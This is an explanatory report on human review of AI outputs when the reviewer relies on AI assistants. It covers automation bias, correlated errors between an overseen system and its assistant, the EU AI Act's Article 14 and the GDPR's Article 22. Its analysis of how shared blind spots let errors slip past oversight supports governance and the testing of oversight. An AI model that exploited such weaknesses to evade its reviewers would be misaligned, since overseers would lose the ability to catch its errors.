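# Human oversight of AI when the reviewer relies on AI help

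## What a human reviewer adds, and how AI help changes it

Human oversight of AI means a person watches an AI system and steps in when it goes wrong. Laws, military directives and medical rules often require it where a mistake could do serious harm. The usual arrangement is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an output before it takes effect. Increasingly, that person also uses AI. A reviewer facing a two-hundred-page file may have a model summarise it, list objections to the system's draft, or assess whether the draft is right. The model may come from the same developer as the system under review, or may even be that system.

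Using AI help to oversee AI is not improper in itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system, and allows the activity to be "technologically supported". But the support can change the value of the check. Here, the overseen system is the AI system whose outputs the person has to check. An assistant is any AI tool the person uses while checking, whether or not it belongs to the overseen system. Assisted review is human checking with an assistant's help.

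Suppose a bank uses an AI system to draft loan decisions. The system reads an application of forty documents and drafts a refusal because it finds no steady income. One of the documents is an employer's letter confirming that the applicant has a permanent job, but it was scanned sideways and the system missed it. The loan officer who has to approve the refusal reads an AI summary of the file, which lists two years of irregular freelance earnings, two late payments, and no savings. The summary is accurate but leaves out the letter. She compares the refusal with the summary, finds that they agree, and signs.

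The loan officer did check the decision, but the record she checked it against was missing the same letter. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, points out that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving things out. It cites figures for AI-written clinical summaries, in which 1.47% of cases contained invented material and 3.45% contained omissions. Omissions are also harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, notes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation in a court filing, but a controlling precedent that the tool missed leaves no trace in the text, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Similarly, the loan officer could find the letter only by going through the forty documents, which the summary was meant to spare her.

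### Catching errors, stopping the system, answering for it

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely state what they want the person to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and preserving employment. The three that matter most for AI-assisted review are catching errors, having the power to stop the system or reverse its decisions, and being someone to hold responsible.

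Most people think of a human reviewer's job as catching errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin taking their tax refunds and wages with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the reviewers contributed, but it suggests that they prevented many false accusations and still let many through.

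The power to stop or reverse an AI's actions is separate from knowledge of those actions, and a person can have either without the other. Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which concerns what the overseer knows, from intervention, which concerns what the overseer can do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces a similar split to aviation, where the human in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human is there to authorise consequential acts. The power to halt is valuable even for someone who cannot spot individual mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) argues that if an attacker has corrupted the models, every check that runs on them has failed too, and only a halt from outside still works.

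Responsibility is the hardest of the three to assign fairly. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly answer for a final decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. But organisations can also hold someone responsible who had none of these. The literature calls such a person a "liability sponge" when they absorb the legal and moral blame, and a "moral crumple zone" when this also shields the technology and the people who built or bought it.

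When the loan officer works from the AI summary, she can still reject the refusal with one click, and her name is still on the decision. An auditor who looked at the procedure would find the same authority and signature as before. But she has lost her chance of noticing the letter. Because she will reverse a refusal only when something looks wrong to her, her power to do so is also worth less in practice.

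AI help can reduce how responsible a reviewer feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving a participant with six, four, two or one. The researchers rigged the last emergency so that every action ended in a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group could also refuse to act, but across the whole experiment participants did that in under 2% of decisions. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a court may hold an overseer liable however responsible she feels. Still, a reviewer whose screen offers no workable option except "approve" is in a similar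 position to the single-action group.

### Automation bias

People who rely on a machine tend to check too little. Psychologists call this automation bias, and they knew about it from cockpits and control rooms long before language models. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). The loan officer's mistake involves some of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias with AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

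*Trusting the Tool* summarises mixed results from having AI assistants explain their answers. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. That condition is hard to meet for the loan file. If the summary linked every statement to a page, the officer could confirm each statement in seconds, but the links would not lead the officer to the letter, because the summary doesn't mention it.

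AI assistants can also improve reviewers' work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, the rulings a court can make against a defendant who never responds. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement, but with its help they matched or beat it on most. They caught the majority of its wrong recommendations but followed some. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound tool because it has raised too many false alarms. Since help can strengthen or weaken a check, its effect needs to be tested for each arrangement, and it depends largely on two features of the arrangement.

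### What kind of help, and from where

One factor is the kind of help. The mildest is evidence-only assistance, in which the assistant searches the file and shows the officer documents, with no verdict, reasoning or confidence score. A summary goes further because it selects and compresses. In a critique, the assistant makes an argument about the draft, for instance that it has counted a debt twice. A verdict is a judgement that the refusal is right or wrong, and a confidence score attaches a number to that verdict. With each step, the officer receives more of a conclusion and less of the material for reaching her own. In the experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people over-relied on a verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence score.

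This order is rough. A critique that points the officer to page 31 may leave her better off than a smooth summary that gives her no reason to open the file. Even providing only evidence involves selection, since a search that cannot read a sideways scan will return a list that looks complete but omits the letter.

The other feature is how closely the assistant is related to the overseen system. This matters because the assistant is useful where the system has made errors, and a closely related model is likely to make the same ones. Models from one developer that share base weights, training data or training methods form a model family.

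| Assistant | What it shares with the overseen system | With the sideways letter |
|---|---|---|
| The same system | Weights, training, prompts, document reader | Probably overlooks it again |
| A model of the same family | Base weights, training data or training methods | May well find the same scan hard to read |
| Another developer's model | Much public training data, often the same document feed | May read it, if the feed delivers it |
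| A non-learned tool, such as a fixed script | No weights or training data | Can list every page the draft never cites, but cannot judge which matter |

The developer's name is only a rough guide to closeness. Ghanem divides closeness into six dimensions: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and what the check is made against. Buying the assistant from a different company addresses the vendor and part of the lineage, but not the tools. In a bank, the tools may be the whole problem. If every model relies on the same software to convert scans to text, and that software garbles the letter, no model receives the correct text, whoever built the model.

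Ghanem's last dimension is easy to forget. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which deals with AI review of AI-written code, argues that a reviewer from another model family is more independent than one from the same family, but that without an outside reference both will still share blind spots on anything rare in their training data. For a loan, the outside references would be the bank's written lending rules and the original documents. Non-learned tools are the most independent because they have no learned habits to share. Ghanem identifies their weakness as coverage, since they check only what somebody wrote them to check.

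A reviewer's judgement is independent when she can disagree with the system's output on the basis of evidence or reasoning that the system did not supply or shape. Both scales describe ways of losing this independence. How much the loss matters depends on where the errors are.

### How errors get past two checks

Two checkers' errors are correlated when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance, given their error rates. Ghanem gives a formula for how correlated errors affect a system and its reviewer as a pair. It adapts a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for computer programs written separately to the same specification.

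Take a case x, say one loan application. Let b(x) be the probability that the system makes an error on it, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. For this case, the chance that an error both occurs and gets past the reviewer is b(x) times t(x). Averaging over all the cases that come in, which is what the symbol E stands for, gives an escape rate of E[bt]. The covariance of two quantities is by definition the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(b,t) = E[bt] − E[b]E[t]. Rearranged:

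P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t)

Most people would calculate the product E[b]E[t]. If the system errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer misses 30% of errors, they expect errors to escape in 3% of cases. This is right only when the covariance between the two rates is zero. It usually isn't, because some cases are hard for everybody, and a shared difficulty that raises both rates makes the covariance positive or, in degenerate cases, zero. Knight and Leveson saw this effect in the 1980s without any shared AI model, when 27 programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The covariance can also be negative, which is preferable, if the reviewer is better at catching errors in the cases where the system makes more of them.

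Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of the bank's applications are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate, b | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewer's miss rate working alone, t | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Reviewer's miss rate with an assistant, t | 2% | 56% | 29% |

If errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, 10% × 30% = 3.0% of applications would end in an uncaught error. The true figure for the reviewer working alone is the average of 2% × 10% and 18% × 50%, which is 4.6%. The 1.6-point difference is the covariance.

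With the assistant, the reviewer misses only 2% of the system's errors on easy cases, where the assistant is excellent. On hard cases the assistant tends to overlook what the system overlooked, and its summary reassures her, so she misses 56%, slightly more than she did alone. Her average miss rate falls from 30% to 29%, which an evaluation that reported only the average would record as a small improvement. But the escape rate is now the average of 2% × 2% and 18% × 56%, or about 5.1%. Of the 1,000 errors the system makes in 10,000 applications, she lets 506 through with the assistant, compared with 460 alone.

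This happens because 900 of the 1,000 errors are in the hard half. A one-point rise in the reviewer's miss rate there lets through as many errors as a nine-point rise on the easy half, so an 8-point improvement on easy cases doesn't make up for a 6-point decline on hard ones. The average miss rate doesn't show this. With a different assistant, she might have missed 18% of errors on easy cases and 40% on hard ones. The average of the two rates would still be 29%, but the escape rate would have dropped to about 3.8%.

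Ghanem expresses the comparison as a single number, the coincident-failure ratio. It is the reviewer's miss rate on the overseen system's own errors, divided by her miss rate on errors planted independently of the system. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer and the system fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means the reviewer is worse at catching this system's errors than at catching errors in general. Suppose the bank plants mistakes evenly across easy and hard applications. Working alone, the reviewer misses 46% of the system's own errors and 30% of the planted ones, a ratio of about 1.53. With the assistant, she misses 50.6% of the system's errors and 29% of the planted ones, and the ratio rises to about 1.74.

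To measure it, an organisation needs a set of cases with known flaws, some made by the system and some planted, and matching cases without flaws. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error and measuring again whenever a model changes. The paper proposes the method but reports no experiment with it. Other researchers have begun to measure how often models make the same mistakes.

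The ratio can mislead when read alone. A reviewer who approves everything misses 100% of the system's errors and 100% of the planted ones, and so scores a perfect 1. The ratio also depends on which errors are planted. If the bank had planted mistakes only in hard applications, the unaided reviewer would have missed 50% of them and 46% of the system's own. Her ratio would have been 0.92, which would have looked better than independent.

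### When the reviewer sees the verdict first

The formula assumes that the system and the reviewer fail independently on any given case. Both may struggle with a badly scanned file, which the formula allows for because b(x) and t(x) are then both high. But on that file, the reviewer's chance of failing must be the same whether or not the system errs. Two people who work through the same application in separate rooms come close to meeting this condition.

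When an officer reads the system's answer first, her chance of missing the employer's letter depends on what the system wrote about that application. If she sees the letter mentioned in the draft refusal, she will go and look at it. If she reads there that the applicant has no steady income, she reads the bank statements with that in mind. The miss rate she showed when working alone therefore no longer applies. The formula still works if t is redefined as her miss rate after she has seen the system's wrong answer, but then someone has to measure it under those conditions. Alternatively, she can commit to a judgement before she sees the answer.

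Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, ran into this problem two decades earlier. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. They thought the procedure closest to the tool's purpose was for the radiologist to read the film alone and only then look at the marks. If radiologists did that, the covariance formula would describe how often the radiologist and the software both miss a suspicious feature. But they doubted that radiologists would keep to this procedure, since looking at the film and marks together is quicker. So for each type of case, they replaced the radiologist's single miss rate with two, one for cancers the software has marked and one for cancers it has not.

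Strigini and colleagues illustrate their model with made-up figures of a realistic size. On easy cancers, the reader misses 14% when the software succeeds and 18% when it fails, so the software's failure makes little difference. On difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. If a tenth of cancers are difficult, reader and software together miss 18.9%. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on the easy cancers lowers that to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. No improvement to the software can push the overall miss rate below what readers miss when the software is right. The researchers admit that the model has a weakness, because a wide gap between the two miss rates may mean that the software sways the reader, or only that the "difficult" category combines some cases that both get right with others that both get wrong.

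*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with a computer tool that marked suspected cancers and once without it. The original trial had found no significant difference on average. The researchers grouped the cancers by how many readers had missed them without the tool, and found that the tool also missed more of the difficult ones. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. They also grouped the readers by skill. With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers. The six most skilled readers caught about 40% of the difficult cancers without the tool, and their detection rate fell by 14.5 percentage points with it. The exact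 size of that loss is unreliable, because it is based on only six readers and 15 cancers and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data.

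## The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement

If an AI assistant can make some reviewers better and others worse, a law that requires human review needs a standard for how good that review must be. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closer to setting one than most laws. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar requirements, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes them as less specific.

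Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight rules, which apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex I covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, policing, border control and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The bank's loan-drafting system would therefore be high-risk when the applicants are private individuals. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

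### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that the Act does not name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although earlier EU policy papers did. So a loan officer's sense of being in charge does little to meet the aim of Article 14(2) if she misses wrongful refusals.

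Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

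Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a person's decision;
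- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example with "the interpretation tools and methods available";
- (d) decide against using the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The requirement is mild, since the provider has to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias but nobody has to show that the overseer resists it. The European Parliament had gone further in an opinion that called for overcoming the bias through safety by design and trained overseers. Recital 73, which explains the oversight rules but is not binding, does not mention the bias.

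Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch, because the awareness requirement falls on the provider while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where motivation and organisation contribute to it along with the system's design. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, in this case the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, but it does not mention automation bias.

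### AI help and effective oversight

Article 14 does not forbid overseers from using AI. Paragraph 1 calls for interface tools and paragraph 4(c) mentions interpretation tools, and neither excludes tools that run on a language model. Recital 73 supports this reading because it calls for high-risk systems to include mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. An AI summary or critique could be such a mechanism. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the bank could add its own AI assistant.

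In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) assumes that human overseers will have some help from the machine. Its example is a system that awards social aid. The officials in charge must receive information from the system in natural language, including how accurate its predictions have been and how consistently it treats similar families. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. In the loan case, an explanation that proof of a permanent job would reverse the refusal might have saved the application, because it would have given the officer a reason to search the forty documents for that proof.

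A ban on AI help would also make oversight unworkable in some fields. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of electricity distribution, where there is far more information than people can process and technological oversight is preferable.

The requirement that people oversee AI "effectively" is difficult to meet. The EU's data protection supervisor warned in a 2025 paper, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, that adding a person to an automated process does not guarantee better outcomes. An overseer who knows the system only through its own summary may have every tool that Article 14 mentions but lack the abilities it lists. If the system wrote both the refusal and the loan officer's summary, she could not detect the unread letter, which item (a) requires her to be able to do, and she had no grounds to override the refusal.

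Article 14(4) introduces all five abilities as means of implementing paragraphs 1 to 3, so they have to contribute to effective oversight that reduces risk. The power to override in item (d), which she had, contributes nothing to this if the overseer never has a reason to use it.

One example in AESIA's guide is hard to reconcile with the guide's own advice. To explain why oversight matters, the guide describes an insulin system that proposes a wrong dose because a faulty device recorded the wrong blood values, and a doctor who fails to check the dose. In a later example, doctors follow the treatment through natural-language information from the system. If the device were faulty, that information would describe a dose that was sensible for the recorded values, so the doctor would need a separate blood test to find the fault.

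Awareness of automation bias would not have helped the loan officer much either, because even a sceptical reading of the summary would not have revealed the letter. Corrêa and colleagues describe over-reliance on AI as a side effect of the explanations and transparency that the Act promotes. They also criticise the Act for having no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last.

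If the loan officer's review was inadequate, it isn't obvious whether the provider or the bank broke the law. The provider must make effective oversight possible. It has a good defence if the software opens all forty documents with one click and the instructions require the officer to look through them before any refusal. The bank would then be at fault if it dropped that step to save time, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions present the summary as the way to review a file, the provider's oversight measure is inadequate, and the bank can argue that it followed the instructions.

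On balance, AI help is compatible with Article 14 as long as the overseer also has access to evidence that the system did not select, and time to examine it. Reviewing only the overseen system's summary probably does not meet the requirement, at least where an omission can do serious harm. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow lighter checks where less is at stake.

Proving a breach would be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions the correct, unbiased result is difficult or impossible to identify, so an authority would struggle to show that automation bias had changed anything. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, traditional compliance tests do not easily fit requirements such as effective oversight. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode" in the system to test users' judgement and how far they trust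 the system. The correct answer is then known, because the tester planted the error. But a reviewer can do well on planted errors and badly on the system's own, and the coincident-failure ratio measures that gap.

### Two people and one assistant

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. For example, if a stadium lawfully uses cameras to match visitors' faces to a list of banned supporters, two trained people must separately confirm a match before stewards turn the visitor away.

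The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers a two-person check disproportionate. This exception covers the fields in which a false match can deprive someone of their liberty or their chance to stay in a country.

Suppose both of the stadium's checkers use the same assistant, which compares the two photographs and reports whether they show the same man. The wording of Article 14(5) gives some support for accepting this, because it specifies how many people must confirm a match but does not mention their tools, and each checker still looks at the match and confirms it. Recital 73 also favours a light procedure. It allows both checkers to work for one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries could be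 a sufficient record of the separate verifications.

However, "separately" must add something to "at least two", or the drafters could have left it out. At a minimum, it rules out having a second person simply countersign the first person's decision. Recital 73 justifies the second check by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. A second checker reduces that danger only if they sometimes catch a false match that the first accepted.

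A shared assistant can remove most of this benefit. As an invented example, suppose each checker, working alone, accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, which is a generous assumption because some faces are hard for everyone, they both accept 4% of false matches (20% × 20%). Now suppose they share an assistant that wrongly confirms 15% of false matches, and both checkers believe it every time. It correctly objects to the other 85%, and each checker independently accepts only 5% of those.

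Each checker now accepts 15% + (85% × 5%), or about 19%, of false matches. This is slightly fewer than before, so testing each checker alone would have shown an improvement. But both checkers accept the same false match 15% + (85% × 5% × 5%), or about 15%, of the time. Out of 1,000 false matches, 152 get past both checkers, compared with 40 when they worked without help.

On the better reading, therefore, two people who rely on the same assistant's verdict have not verified separately. A tool that only enlarges and aligns the photographs is different, because each person still has to make the comparison. An assistant that picks out features to compare, such as the shape of an ear, is a harder case, because it could direct both people to the same misleading similarity.

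No court has had to decide this, because the rule does not apply yet. In its guide, AESIA only repeats the requirement and tells organisations to have a procedure for it. Inspectors may also find it hard to tell the arrangements apart. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match, but inspectors could not tell from the names what those people had relied on.

### When the assistant is itself high-risk

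Article 14(4)(b) concerns over-reliance on the output of "a high-risk AI system". If the bank buys its summarising assistant separately, the provision may not cover an officer's over-reliance on the summary. That depends on whether the assistant also counts as high-risk, either alone or as part of a larger system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This seems to include a drafting system combined with an assistant whose summary the officer uses to approve or reject the draft. If so, Article 14 would cover the assistant too, and the officer would need to understand the assistant's limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

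An assistant might also avoid high-risk classification under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in the Annex III fields, including those that perform only a preparatory task. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under the draft, referring a person to relevant data could be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role and loses the exemption. This distinction is close to the one between evidence-only assistance and a verdict. A summary is hard to place because it selects facts without formally recommending anything. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, so an assistant that assessed the applicant's reliability would not qualify. A search tool that qualifies on its own might still be part of a high-risk combination.

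Many reviewers will open a general chatbot. The European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. If the maker does exclude them but the bank sets up the chatbot to assess loan applications, the bank may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

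Mayer Brown reports that, for products under Annex I, the draft counts supervising another system as a safety function. An AI system that monitors another AI system in such a product could therefore be a safety component and require human oversight itself.

The law firms Arthur Cox and Addleshaw Goddard both report that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. The bank's software company therefore could not argue that an officer's signature on every refusal makes its system low-risk. The officer's check is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

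These guidelines are not final. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. There was no news of adoption by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also covers only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which would be the natural place to address AI help for overseers.

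### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not change the wording of Article 14 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, but a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit individual requirements where product law protects people at least as well (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

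Mayer Brown notes that a system already in service when the rules start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its loan system in November 2027 and does not change its design could keep using it without meeting Article 14.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume its system meets the requirements that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, October 2026 version) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

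The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, released the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. ISO/IEC has a separate international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but following it would create a presumption of compliance with the Act only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

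The European draft goes beyond the Act on some points, according to the contents list published by DIN. One clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of it. Another, on remote biometric identification, is headed "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms", which suggests that the drafters take "separately" to require independent reviews rather than just two signatures. That clause applies only to biometric identification, so it would not cover loan officers or doctors. None of the headings mentions AI tools that help the reviewer, and the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page.

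Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The clause on testing would be an obvious place for that reference. But a test under that clause would reveal little about assisted review if the reviewers took it without the AI assistant they use at work.

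## Data protection law: when human review makes a decision no longer automated

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a system lets people oversee it properly, while Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns whether a person took the decision at all. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". The restriction applies if software refuses a loan by itself, but not if a loan officer decides. Because the restriction either applies or doesn't, each time an officer signs a refusal that software drafted, someone has to determine whether the officer's part counts as taking the decision.

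*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule on solely automated decisions to a 1978 French law. Under that law, courts could not rely solely on automated processing for any decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour.

### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. The loan example easily meets the requirement about effect, because Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

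A company may still automate such a decision when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the company actually applied (case C-203/22). A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or a court.

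For the applicant whose employer's letter the system missed, these rights could be more useful than the loan officer's review. The applicant knows the letter was in the file, so an explanation that the system had found no steady income would have exposed the mistake. But a poor review can leave an applicant worse off than no review, because if the officer's signature makes the refusal a human decision, Article 22 no longer guarantees that explanation or the right to contest the refusal.

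European regulators foresaw that companies might add a person just to escape the rule. Their 2017 guidelines, which Rijo summarises, require human involvement to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if the reviewer rubber-stamps the scores. Under British and European guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* adds that they must also consider all the available input data, interpret the recommendation and weigh further factors.

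The loan officer compared the refusal with the summary, so she did not rubber-stamp it in the ordinary sense. But she opened none of the forty documents that made up the input data. Her review therefore probably falls short of the regulators' wording, and the bank's refusal remains an automated decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, after 171 French drivers complained. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had closed some permanently, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).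 The case is easier than the loan officer's because the authority classed the decisions as fully automated, so it did not have to say how good a human review would need to be if it relied on what the software reported about a driver.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) came closer to that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving an unfavourable score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how the score worked and to erase data OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained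 to Hesse's data protection authority and sued after it declined to act. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody could give OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender that had made one did not know the logic behind SCHUFA's score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage in which the judges saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 this way and leave a gap in legal protection.

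The judges closed the gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. The case then returned to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

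According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the weak point in the reasoning is the treatment of a score as a "decision". For this, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' practice, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Two other points were much clearer, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit.

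A bank could argue that an AI summary differs from a SCHUFA score. The ruling concerned a probability value, a single number that a lender can compare with a cut-off, whereas two officers could read the same page of facts and disagree. But the ruling relied on the number's effect on the outcome, and a summary can have the same effect if officers refuse nearly everyone whose summary mentions irregular earnings and no savings. The argument for treating AI output like a score is stronger when an assistant writes "weak income stability", because it has then evaluated the applicant and not just selected facts. The argument is weakest for a search tool that returns documents.

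The ruling weakens the argument that a decision must be human because a human took the last step. By the same reasoning, it is unclear whether an officer who draws strongly on an AI summary has made her own decision. The ruling does not establish what a lender's employee would have to do to avoid drawing strongly on a score.

How often officers follow the software is a poor measure of how well they review it, although the words "in almost all cases" might lead a regulator to count it. In the earlier invented example, the software made 1,000 errors in 10,000 applications. The officer caught 540 of them without the assistant and 494 with it. If she never reversed a correct draft, she followed the software in 94.6% of cases without the assistant and 95.1% with it. Even an officer who caught every error would have followed it in 90%. A regulator would learn more from the drafts that were wrong,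 but someone would first have to identify them.

### The proposal to change Article 22

Article 22 may change, but it had not by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Rijo notes that the Commission tried to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition. The part of the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties is already law, but the GDPR amendments are progressing more slowly.

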